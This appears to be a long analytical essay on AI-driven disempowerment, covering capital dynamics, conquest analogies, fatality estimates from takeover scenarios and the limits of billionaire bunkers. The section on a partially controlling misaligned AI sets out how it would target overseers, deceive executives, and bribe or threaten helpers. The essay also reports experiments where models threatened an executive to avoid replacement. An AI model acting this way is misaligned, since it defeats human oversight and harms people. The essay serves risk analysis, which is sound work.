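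Kulveit also doubts that people who kept formal power would keep real power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what had happened to those two. On this reading, the monarchy's history looks more like a violent AI takeover followed by surrenders than like a gradual loss of power. The surviving royal family also kept its palaces, so losing power need not mean losing wealth.

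The landed aristocracy lost its position with less violence. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses its decline during the Industrial Revolution as a warning to people who expect to live off their share of an AI economy. Duvenaud makes the same comparison. English landowners had land and political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. A commenter on the essay replied that aristocrats were never a single class with a shared interest in stopping industry. Some prospered from it. The Grosvenor family, which owned the fields that became London's Mayfair and Belgravia, is still among the richest in Britain. Landowners as a group also dominated British politics for about a century after the first factories opened, so this precedent suggests a slow, mostly relative loss.

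AI advisers might weaken leaders by drafting decisions for them to approve. There is a precedent in Ming China, where secretaries drafted replies to official papers and the emperor approved them. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares the emperor with an official who signs what an AI has drafted. She may refuse, but she takes all the blame if she overrules the AI and is wrong, whereas she can blame the system if she follows it and it is wrong. Signing is therefore safer for her career even when she has doubts. A founder who controls his company's votes faces less pressure because nobody can dismiss him for ignoring his software, but he may still lack the time or knowledge to check it.

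Competition puts more pressure on people at the top. If one army's AI can fire within a second and its rival's AI must wait a minute for a general's approval, the second army has a strong reason to stop requiring that approval. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight and then abandon it because it would leave their country behind. Davidson thinks governments could agree on limits, because only a few countries lead and truthful AI would help them negotiate. But each government would have to trust the others' AI to keep the agreement. Davidson concedes that checking an AI might mean inspecting the data and code behind it, which no government would want to reveal.

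Kulveit's most difficult question for Davidson is whom the government's AI would obey. If it serves the state as an institution, ministers may end up approving decisions that none of them made. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved towards dictatorship. The president, at least, would then keep power, but Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist this arrangement. Davidson asks why, in the first case, officials would not notice the problem and change the AI's goals. They might well do so if one of them had the authority, but in a democracy hundreds of people share that authority.

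Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 AI companies competing for customers who preferred flattering AI to AI that told them unwelcome truths. The companies stopped offering honest warnings because the warnings made their products look bad, and eventually their own executives had no honest adviser either. The elites had only a weak motive to stop this, because they were not going to die. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, since AI has to be accurate on questions that people can check.

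### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence causes another, but few ways a loss provokes people to reverse it. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 for limits on AI use. He thinks displaced professionals may organise better than earlier workers did, but they might face a rival bloc of companies, employees and suppliers whose incomes depend on AI.

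The screenwriters won limits on AI because studios still needed scripts from them. The Luddites had less success, partly because the government could send soldiers against them. If AI does the writing and the soldiering, protesters could not gain leverage by refusing to do either. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist.

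Protest could speed up the loss of freedom. Duvenaud argues that a state can tolerate road blockades when most people have jobs to return to. If 30 or 40% of people had nothing else to do and could use AI to help them organise, governments might restrict protest to survive. They would also lose a practical reason to allow free movement, because they would no longer need people to travel to work.

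Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stronger labour protections and welfare states than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over companies. A worker in Denmark might keep an income and some political influence for decades longer than one in a country without such protections. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to reduce these differences, but don't show how quickly.

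### When AI-run companies grow faster than people's savings

An invented example shows how people at the top could lose their position while growing richer. Suppose people own 99% of the world's capital and AI-run entities own 1%. All capital earns 30% a year, but people spend a third of their return on themselves. Human capital therefore grows by 20% a year and AI capital by 30%. The shares are equal after t years, when

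99 × 1.2ᵗ = 1 × 1.3ᵗ, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.3/1.2) ≈ 57.

| Year | Share owned by people | Share owned by AI-run entities | Human capital compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 1 |
| 20 | 95% | 5% | 38 times |
| 40 | 80% | 20% | 1,470 times |
| 57 | 51% | 49% | about 33,000 times |
| 80 | 14% | 86% | about 2.2 million times |

The owners would hardly notice for decades. People who own nothing would have no share in year 0 or year 57, so when AI overtakes humanity makes no difference to their share.

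Small owners would also fall behind before large ones. A family with $500,000 that spends $50,000 a year uses up a tenth of its capital, the rate in the example. Someone with $10 billion who spends $50 million a year uses up only 0.5%, so that fortune would grow by 29.5% and almost keep pace with the AI. Small owners could catch up by saving more once they were rich, but in the example, people as a whole never save more.

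Earth could not sustain growth at these rates for 57 years, because land or energy would run short well before then. AI-run companies with a fifth of the capital might already bid the prices of both beyond what people with small fixed incomes could afford.

The example also depends on AI-run entities owning something to begin with. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses corporations run by AI and owned by humans, suggests that the owner of a successful company might pay its AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for the AI's own goals. If owners never did this and no AI acquired assets in another way, the AI share would stay at zero.

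In that case inequality between people would matter more. Laine argued in an earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, that AI that replaces labour would entrench whoever was already powerful. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* restates the argument in terms of investment. If everyone had an equally good AI adviser, every fortune would grow at the same rate, and nobody could overtake anyone else by working or starting a business. The wealth distribution would freeze, with people who own nothing at the bottom. The post considers it fairly likely, however, that governments would tax large fortunes enough to undo this.

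An annual tax of about 7.7% on the capital of AI-run entities could also stop the AI share from growing, because it would hold them to the same growth as people (1.3 × (1 − 0.077) = 1.2). The tax might be hard to collect. Officials would have to know which companies AI controlled, and other countries would have to charge a similar tax, or the companies would move.

### Who loses influence first, and who could stop it

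Workers in rich countries would probably lose bargaining power first, because their employers are adopting AI fastest. People in poor autocracies might lose it later but would suffer more, since they have few savings and no real vote, and their main protection is that their rulers still need or fear them.

Well-paid professionals would lose influence next. Officials, officers, judges and journalists have influence because institutions depend on their work, and they would lose it as AI took over the drafting, investigating and deciding. Elected politicians might stay in office after losing control, approving laws they had no practical way to check. The owners of the largest fortunes, the heads of AI companies and the leaders of the most powerful states would lose influence last, if at all.

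That last group could stop the process as long as its AI obeyed it. But each step towards automation would probably make its members richer or more powerful, so they would have little motive to stop it until they were in danger themselves, and by then they might be unable to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that definition, disempowerment would not be permanent while a group of owners could still switch off the machines, even if everyone else had been powerless for decades.

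Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. That may be a reasonable risk for the people at the top. Workers and voters have more to lose by waiting. They can still strike and vote out a government now, but strikes and votes would give them less influence each year that AI took over more of their work.

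## A misaligned AI with partial control: whom it would target, use or ignore

Davidson expects the heads of governments and AI companies to keep their power as long as their AI obeys them. A misaligned AI might treat the same people as its most dangerous opponents.

In a partial takeover, the AI would have lasting control of some things but not others. It might run one country's ports and power stations through officials who follow its instructions, while other governments decide that removing it isn't worth the losses. Most writing on AI takeover is about a more complete takeover. For example, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Paul Christiano, 2023) uses "takeover" to mean total human disempowerment.

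### Why an AI might stop short of full control

An AI might have only partial control because it is too weak to take more. It could be good enough at hacking and persuasion to capture a company but unable to defeat an army, or a rival AI might already control the rest.

The AI might also prefer a bargain to a war. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* cites a view common among social scientists, that war usually does more damage than compromise. Suppose an AI controls a third of a country's electricity supply and has an even chance of winning all of it in a war that would destroy 40%. Fighting would leave it with an average of half the remaining 60%, or 30% of the original supply, which is slightly less than the third it already has. The government has even more reason to avoid the war, because it would expect the same 30% but starts with two-thirds. But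 it may still decide to attack now if it thinks the AI will be much stronger in two years.

Partial control might also satisfy an AI whose aims need few resources. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), doubts that such modest aims would protect people for long. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that persists with hard problems, because it earns more money. This is a good reason to expect some AI systems to have large ambitions, though it doesn't show that any could achieve them. Partial control therefore seems more likely to result from a stalemate, or to be a step towards greater control, than to satisfy the AI.

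### Who could stop it, and who could help it

An AI's reasons for acting against a person would depend on what that person could do to it. Suppose an AI values its data centres at 100 units, and a chief executive has a 20% chance of shutting them down. Stopping her is worth up to 20 units to the AI. If an ordinary citizen has a one-in-a-billion chance, stopping him is worth only a ten-millionth of a unit, and almost any action against him would use resources worth more than that.

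By this reasoning, the first targets would be the heads of AI companies, military commanders, and officials who can cut off electricity or order an attack. Some people on ordinary pay would also be targets, such as a technician with the keys to a data centre or an engineer who reads its security logs. A billionaire who only owns shares can't switch anything off, so would be less of a threat than either.

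Killing a chief executive might be a poor way for the AI to stop her from interfering, because the board would appoint a successor and the police would investigate. The AI would gain more if she believed nothing was wrong and kept signing the documents it drafted. She could lose control of her company but keep her salary, and her life would be in most danger if she discovered what the AI was doing.

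An AI with partial control would also need help. It can't sign a lease or appear before a regulator in its own name, so it would look for people with money, authority or access. Bribes are cheapest where pay is low. A guard who earns $10,000 a year might open a door for $50,000, which is five years' pay, but an executive who makes $5 million a year earns that in about four days. Threats may work better on the executive, who has a reputation and a fortune to lose.

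A misaligned AI could also use governments. A heavily indebted state might lease land and a power station to a company without asking whether an AI controlled the company. Ministers would collect the fees while households had power cuts. This is a better reason to think a catastrophe would fall on the poor than the idea that an AI would dislike them.

Most people have no money, authority or access that an AI would need, and it might ignore them. They could still suffer from fighting, pollution, or the loss of land and electricity. In 2008 two spills from a Shell pipeline ruined fishing around Bodo, in the Niger Delta. Nobody set out to harm the residents, whose work the oil business did not need. In 2015 Shell agreed to pay £55 million, including about £2,200 for each of 15,600 people. They got the money because they could sue in London, but people living beside an AI's power stations might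 have no court that could make it pay.

People who pose no threat to an AI individually could threaten it as a group. Ten million voters could elect a government that promised to bomb the data centres, so an AI might try to influence what they believed or discredit their leaders. An engineered disease would put unimportant people in greater danger, because releasing it would take hardly any more effort for many victims than for a few, and being unimportant would no longer protect anyone.

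Real AI systems provide very little evidence about whom a misaligned AI would target, use or ignore. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models threatened a fictional executive who was about to replace them, but the experimenters had given them a reason to threaten him and the means to do it, so we can learn little from their choice of target. In 2026, models from several companies entered real companies' systems during security tests, but they were pursuing tasks that people had set, not gathering power for themselves. These cases show that a model can harm people while pursuing a goal, but a takeover would also require it to plan for months, evade detection and stop governments from taking back what it had seized.

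### Emperors, nobles and commoners in the Spanish conquests

History offers better evidence about how a small group takes over a large society. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses the early sixteenth-century conquests to argue that an AI would not need overwhelming power to take over. Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, stresses that he is not a historian.

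Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) puts the Aztec empire's population at about 6 million, or 12,000 for every Spaniard. Cortés entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and gave orders through him. Moctezuma died in captivity in 1520.

Francisco Pizarro did much the same in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and captured him. Atahualpa's armies held back, probably because they feared the Spanish would kill him. Atahualpa stayed alive for several months by giving the Spanish a roomful of gold, but then they executed him anyway. The Spanish targeted the two emperors first because so many people obeyed them.

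The Spanish recruited the emperors' rivals as allies. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors. Many of the warriors came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle.

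Comments on that talk describe how the Spanish ruled afterwards. They did not at first speak the local languages, so they governed through local nobles and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Tlaxcala received better treatment than its neighbours. Some members of the royal families also did well. Moctezuma's daughter Isabel received the town of Tacuba, with the right to its people's tribute and labour. Paullu, an Inca prince who sided with the Spanish against his half-brother Manco, became one of the richest men in Cuzco. But such favour was insecure. Manco had himself been a Spanish puppet until Spanish abuse drove him to rebel, and Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies in Mexico.

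Commoners did most of the work for the Spanish. From the 1570s, many highland communities in Peru had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver and mercury mines each year. Local lords chose the men and were themselves exempt. Smallpox and other diseases killed far more people than the fighting did. Disease also killed rulers, including Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, who had reigned for about 80 days.

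Some readers objected that disease, not diplomacy, explained the conquests. Kokotajlo answered that a Portuguese commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, captured ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513 without help from any plague. Disease caused most of the deaths, whichever of them is right about why the Spanish won.

The highest-ranking people were therefore targets, while those a little below them were useful. The nobles who did best had followers to offer and a grudge against the emperor. An AI might find its first allies among people in a similar position, such as the owners of a company losing to its competitors or the officers of an army losing a civil war. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the advisers are the real rulers and use their followers to suppress everyone else.

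### Where the comparison with the conquests fails

The Spanish needed local nobles partly because they couldn't speak to the rest of the population. An AI speaks every major language and could send instructions to millions of people at once, so it might have little use for the modern equivalent of those nobles. It could also copy itself, whereas Pizarro had to wait for reinforcements to arrive by ship.

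The Spanish also needed subjects in Peru to mine silver and grow food, so they had a reason to keep commoners alive even though they treated them terribly. An AI would need human workers only until it had enough robots. After that, its human allies would be at risk, as a human dictator's helpers would be once AI could do their jobs.

Indigenous nobles could also appeal to the conquerors' superiors. Leaders in Tlaxcala sent delegations to the king of Spain to defend their privileges, and sometimes succeeded. An AI would have no such superior, although governments outside its territory might put pressure on it.

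Unlike the conquerors, who came from outside, an AI would probably start inside the institutions it took over. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, expects AI systems to be embedded in armies and economies by the time they surpass people in many fields. This gives an AI a better starting position than Cortés had, but it also lets people test the AI before they rely on it, an advantage the Aztecs lacked.

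If several AI systems shared power, people might have less to bargain with. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* points to the Scramble for Africa in the late nineteenth century, when European states divided most of the continent by negotiating with one another. African rulers could sometimes play one power against another, but they were not represented at the Berlin conference that set the rules.

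### How many people a takeover would kill

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the basic argument for expecting everyone to die. An AI indifferent to people could use the energy in plants and animals, and eventually all the sunlight that reaches Earth. People might also build a competing AI, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever. He says people still keep horses because some people like them, and nobody knows how to make an AI like people in that way.

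Christiano replied that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. He guesses that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on causes most people hardly think about. Even a very slight concern for people could therefore be enough to save them. Christiano still thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions. AI systems might fight one another and grab whatever they needed to win. A weak AI might threaten people and carry out the threats, or be unable to make itself safe without killing them. Some AI systems might have a goal incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

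Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that misaligned AI has seized effectively all power and guesses that about half of the people alive would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He divides that chance roughly as follows:

| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
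| An AI that actively wants to kill people | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |

For industrial growth, he starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI might be impatient, or locked in a race with other AI systems. That leaves

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 70%

as the chance that a small motive exists and works. He raises this to about 75% because some AI systems might have a stronger motive or not want rapid growth. In the remaining 25% of cases, a large fraction of people die. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die from all causes together, so the overall share is

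0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%.

Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and small changes to his guesses would move the total a good deal.

Yudkowsky disputes the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take so little of its resources. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it, since he would rather spend it on something he wants. In Yudkowsky's view, people's survival therefore depends on whether the AI wants them to live. Trade would not save them either, because their work could be worth less to the AI than the resources they need to live, just as horses could still do useful work after the car was invented, but often not enough to pay for their hay.

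Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive to spare people would kill them all, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely an AI is to have even a slight motive. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to replace people with a version it liked better, as conservationists might redesign nature to stop animals from suffering. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AIs won't care "in the way that matters".

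A commenter on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a related problem. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly preferred to keep people alive might use all its resources for something it preferred more. Greenblatt replied that he means a willingness, which people often have, to give up a tiny share of resources however large the total is. Nobody yet knows whether training would produce this willingness in an AI, and evidence from present models can't settle the question.

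### What the estimates imply for rich and poor

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, wealth would offer almost no protection. Suppose wealth halves a person's risk of dying in a takeover that leaves survivors but makes no difference in an extinction. On Greenblatt's figures, a rich person's overall risk of dying would fall from 51% to 38%. If extinction were 95% likely, the risk would fall only from about 97% to 96%.

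Even the 13-point advantage may be too high. An AI with all the world's resources would have no use for anyone's money, so it would not sell places in whatever habitat it left for people. A comment on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* points out that even if an AI inherited a little kindness from humans, we could not infer which humans it would care about. If it learned its concern from text, it might care more about the kinds of people who appear most often in that text, who are disproportionately from rich countries. But this is a guess, and an AI that only wanted humanity to continue could keep a few thousand people from anywhere.

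Wealth would matter more for surviving the takeover itself. A war over data centres and military bases would start mostly in the United States, China and other countries with advanced AI, and rich residents could leave sooner than poor ones. A pandemic would also reach countries with few hospitals, where most people could not afford to stay at home for months.

Another reply to Greenblatt argues that these middle outcomes are unlikely. Most aircraft accidents kill nobody, and most of the rest kill either a few passengers or all of them. Similarly, people might stop an AI early, or the AI might overwhelm all their defences. Wealth would then decide who lived in only a narrow range of disasters.

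That range is widest when the AI has only partial control, but this case might also be unusually violent. Greenblatt suggests that an AI without full power could be safer if it exterminated most people, because they could still threaten it. He also thinks it might spare people to keep human allies for a while. He and his commenters disagree about whether human coups, which are often surprisingly bloodless, are a useful guide. One commenter objected that a human ruler, unlike an AI, needs people to rule over. Greenblatt replied that rulers who get their income from minerals also need few citizens, and another commenter answered that such rulers avoid massacres because other countries would stop buying from them.

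That last restraint would apply only while the AI still depended on outsiders. During that time, a mine owner or a port official could sell it something it needed, and it might leave a nearby farmer alone. Once it could supply and defend itself, it would no longer need anything from the owner or the official.

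## Bunkers, remote estates and private guards: what they protect against

Some rich people have prepared refuges to keep a small group alive through a disaster. If refuges work, critics who expect the rich to escape are partly right, and AI executives who own one have less of a selfish reason to be careful. Most of what we know about refuges comes from journalists, and a few old remarks have become better known than the evidence justifies.

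### What journalists have confirmed

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, owns the best-documented shelter. In 2023 *Wired* used planning documents to describe his estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. It includes an underground space of about 5,000 square feet with its own food and energy, an escape hatch and what looks like a blast-resistant door. Zuckerberg called it "a little shelter" and compared it to a basement (Smith, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound*). The documents show nothing on the scale of the "vast underground city" that some of the builders, who had signed non-disclosure agreements, guessed they were working on.

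Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 after spending only 12 days there, according to RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality*. Most applicants have to live in the country for several years. Thiel later applied to build a partly buried complex in the hills of the South Island for himself and his guests. In 2022 the local authorities refused permission because the complex would spoil the landscape.

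Sam Altman's reputation as a survivalist comes mainly from a 2016 interview with The New Yorker. He said he tried not to think too much about the end of the world, then listed his supplies, including gold, guns, gas masks and antibiotics, and mentioned land he could fly to in Big Sur, California. In October 2026 he told Vanity Fair that his ranch could run without outside utilities but denied having an armed bunker, according to *Конец света по подписке. Бесплатная версия доступна всем, премиальная — миллиардерам* (Antipov, 2026).

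The evidence about AI companies is weaker. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that he said this to new researchers in the summer of 2023 and told them nobody would have to go in. There is no evidence that OpenAI built a bunker.

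The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that people at Anthropic had considered buying remote land. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026) stresses that they only discussed it, in the company's early days, whereas The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) describes employees as already scouting for properties.

Der Spiegel's article on the "AI princes" brought these stories back into the news in November 2026 but seems to have added little about refuges. According to Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026), the magazine retold the stories about Zuckerberg, Thiel and Altman, and reported that AI companies were modelling a cyberattack that would stop banks, power and water at once. Life.ru dates Altman's list to 2016, but РБК's *Spiegel рассказал, как «князья ИИ» готовятся к концу света* (2026)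 says he is stocking up now.

The best-known statistic is a guess from 2017, when Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, said that "fifty-plus percent" of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of "apocalypse insurance" (Stacy, 2026, *THE BUNKER CLASS*). He compared the decision to buying a holiday home, so some of these hideaways may be little more than holiday homes. In late 2026 the German newspaper Bild was still using his estimate as if it were current, according to a Говорит Москва report titled *Bild*.

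Well-paid professionals can afford some refuges. RTÉ found places in South Dakota bunkers for $55,000, while a Swiss firm charges $10 million to $100 million for a private bunker. Officeholders can use taxpayer-funded bunkers. For 30 years the US government kept one ready for Congress beneath a hotel in West Virginia, until a newspaper revealed it in 1992.

### Eight threats compared

A refuge helps if its supplies outlast the danger and the owner has something to come back to. Threats differ a great deal in whether they meet these conditions.

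| Threat | What the refuge needs | How long it must last | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short blackout | Water, a stove, cash, perhaps a generator | Hours to two weeks | Yes, but so does a cheap kit at home |
| Engineered pandemic | Isolation before anyone inside is infected | Months to several years | Yes, more than against any other threat |
| Nuclear war | Thick walls and clean air, then a large store of food | Weeks for fallout, years for failed harvests | Yes, for people who are already there |
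| Unrest | Distance and guards | Days to months | Usually |
| Long collapse | Farmland, tools, skilled people and good neighbours | Years to decades | At first |
| Hostile government | A hiding place nobody will betray | As long as the government lasts | Rarely, and exile is better |
| Misaligned AI | An AI that has no reason or no means to find it | Unknown | Perhaps, if the AI has only partial control |
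| Permanent loss of income or power | Nothing a refuge can store | For life | No |

Nuclear war combines a short danger with a long one. A standard approximation for the radiation from fallout is

R(t) = R₁ × t^(−1.2),

where R₁ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion and t is the time in hours. The rate falls to about a tenth after seven hours and a thousandth after two weeks, so a fortnight underground avoids most of the dose. But smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Storing enough food for that is surprisingly cheap. An adult can live on about 250 kilograms of grain a year, so 75 people would need some 94 tonnes for five years, which costs less than $30,000 at normal prices. A missile takes around half an hour to cross from Russia to the United States, though, and a jet needs more than 12 hours to get from California to New Zealand.

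Private guards can work well against unrest as long as the economy still functions and their employers can pay them. South Africa has at least three times as many private guards as police officers. When rioting killed more than 350 people there in July 2021, guards and armed residents blocked the roads into many better-off suburbs. The guards were still earning wages, and the police returned within days.

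In a long collapse, an estate's safety would depend more on its neighbours than on its walls. Antipov reports that Zuckerberg's ranch on Kauai has farmland and could house more than 100 people. But about 73,000 people live on the island, and Hawaii imports most of its food. If ships stopped coming, as they might in a long power outage, the ranch would be one of the few places on Kauai with a large store of food.

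A hostile government can look up who owns a ranch and wait outside a bunker indefinitely. Saddam Hussein had palaces and bunkers across Iraq, but American soldiers found him hiding in a hole near a farmhouse within nine months of his losing power in 2003. A foreign passport and money abroad would be more useful, although the host country can change its rules, as New Zealand did in 2018 when it banned most foreigners from buying homes.

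A misaligned AI would have more reason to hunt for the head of an AI company than for a retired investor on a ranch. Vanity Fair reported in 2017 that Elon Musk described Mars as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, replied that the AI would follow people there.

A refuge protects least against permanent changes. Its owner could live comfortably underground for five years and still come out to the same dictator, or to an economy where lawyers still can't find work. A professional who fears losing her job to AI would do better to keep $55,000 in savings than to spend it on a refuge.

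### Why a pandemic is the best case

A group that meets no outsiders is safe from most infectious diseases, because people carry them from place to place. Its refuge can have ordinary walls, but the group needs food, medicine and the discipline to refuse visitors until there is a vaccine or the disease has died down.

Isolation protected the people of American Samoa, mostly poor farmers and fishermen, during the influenza pandemic of 1918–19. The governor closed the islands to infected ships, and nobody there died of the disease. In neighbouring Western Samoa, which New Zealand governed, officials let a ship from Auckland land its sick passengers, and about a fifth of the population died.

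An engineered pandemic could be much worse than a natural one, because its makers could look for a pathogen that kills a large share of its victims and spreads before symptoms appear. AI may make this easier. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. According to The Korea Daily, Bill Gates told NBC in September 2026 that AI in the hands of malicious people was "powerful enough to cause a billion deaths".

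Silent spread would also be the greatest danger to a refuge. Suppose 30 people retreat when one person in 1,000 around them is infected. The chance that at least one of them brings the disease along is

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%.

If infections double every three days and the group hesitates for ten days, about one person in 100 is infected and the chance rises to 26%. Quarantining each person for a few weeks on arrival would help if the shelter has enough separate rooms and the group knows how long an infected person can go without symptoms.

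Deliveries add to the risk. If each one has a 1% chance of bringing in the disease, a refuge with weekly deliveries has a 59% chance of staying uninfected for a year. The rich can reduce that risk by stocking up in advance. Many poor people have to go out to earn each day's food, so they couldn't stay in a sealed shelter unless someone replaced their income.

### Covid-19 as a test of exit plans

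New Zealand, the favourite destination in many exit plans, kept Covid-19 out better than almost any other country. By the end of 2020 it had recorded 25 deaths, about 5 per million people, compared with more than 1,000 per million in the United States.

Some rich Americans reached New Zealand before it closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020. Bloomberg reported that April that a Silicon Valley executive had left for his bunker there, but first had to ask the company that built it how to open the door. After the border closed, owning a house or bunker in the country was no longer enough to get in. Thiel could still have entered because he was a citizen, with or without the complex he wanted to build.

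Even New Zealand citizens had to book a place in a quarantine hotel, and in 2021 thousands waited abroad for months because there were too few rooms. Money and fame did create some exceptions. The government admitted film crews and sailing teams on economic grounds. In January 2021 it let in Google's co-founder Larry Page after his child fell ill in Fiji, as it did in other medical emergencies. Once he was in the country, officials could approve his application for residence under a scheme for people who invested at least NZ$10 million.

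The best refuge of the COVID-19 pandemic was a public one. New Zealand's closed border protected cleaners as well as millionaires, and most of the people it saved had not chosen the country as a refuge.

Wealth improved people's chances of surviving the Covid-19 pandemic even without a bunker. In its first months, people in the poorest areas of England died of the disease at about twice the rate of people in the richest areas, after adjusting for age. In California, deaths among cooks of working age rose by about 60%. Professionals could work from home, and the richest blocks of New York lost at least 40% of their residents that spring as people moved to second homes. Officeholders were more exposed because they kept meeting people. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, spent several nights in intensive care, and the prime minister of Eswatini died.

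The richest people did best. Forbes put the combined wealth of the world's billionaires at $8 trillion in spring 2020 and $13.1 trillion a year later, partly because share prices had been low when it made the first estimate. But Covid-19 killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected in most countries. Nurses, lorry drivers and supermarket staff kept working, and the institutions that made wealth useful kept running. If a disease killed half the people it infected, many of those workers would stay at home, and a family in a second home on Long Island would soon run short of food.

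### Getting there, and staying alive

Most exit plans assume there will be time to leave. In Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, a 2017 radio interview, the journalist Evan Osnos said that the wealthy survivalists he met feared a gradual loss of social order more than a sudden disaster. They thought cities would become less and less safe until it was time to go. One of their worries was that people who lost their jobs to AI would turn on the people who had built it.

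In a slow crisis, it is hard to know when to leave. People who leave at every alarm have to abandon their jobs and take their children out of school several times for nothing, but if they wait for certainty, they may find the airports closed. On 11 September 2001, within an hour of the first attack, the US authorities ordered every civilian aircraft to land, and they kept most private planes on the ground for days. Private jet owners also need a pilot, who may prefer to stay with his family.

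Once inside, the owner has to keep the place running. A converted missile silo in Kansas, where apartments cost about $3 million, has food and fuel for 75 people. Its developer told Osnos that it could run indefinitely by growing vegetables and farming fish. The best-known experiment with a sealed habitat began in 1991, when eight people shut themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona that covered more than a hectare and cost well over $100 million. Within 16 months the oxygen had fallen so low that the managers had to pump more in. The crew were often hungry, and they split into two hostile factions. A bunker with air vents would not run out of oxygen, but growing enough food in a small space would be just as difficult.

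The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff similarly argues in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (2022) that the owner of a small private island depends on deliveries more than most people do. An indoor garden can become contaminated, and solar panels and water filters need servicing and replacement parts. Stockpiled parts can keep the equipment running for some years if someone knows how to fit them.

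Medical care is harder to store. In 1961 the only doctor at a Soviet base in Antarctica had to remove his own appendix, and Australia still requires its doctors to have theirs removed before they spend a winter there. Antarctic crews are fit adults who have passed medical tests, and someone usually comes for them in the spring. A refuge for an ageing billionaire and his relatives would have more heart attacks and cancers, and perhaps births, with no hospital to send anyone to. It would cope much better with a surgeon, a nurse, a mechanic and some farmers, but the owner would then rely on a surgeon who had less need of him.

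### How to keep the guards loyal

Rushkoff once travelled to a desert resort to give a talk and found an audience of five very rich men, at least two of them billionaires. They asked whether to go to Alaska or New Zealand, and whether a shelter should have its own air supply. Then one of them, who had almost finished building a bunker, asked how he could keep control of his guards after "the event", and the group spent the rest of the hour on that question. One of the five had arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound on his signal, but he did not know how he would pay them once money was worthless, or what would stop them choosing their own leader.

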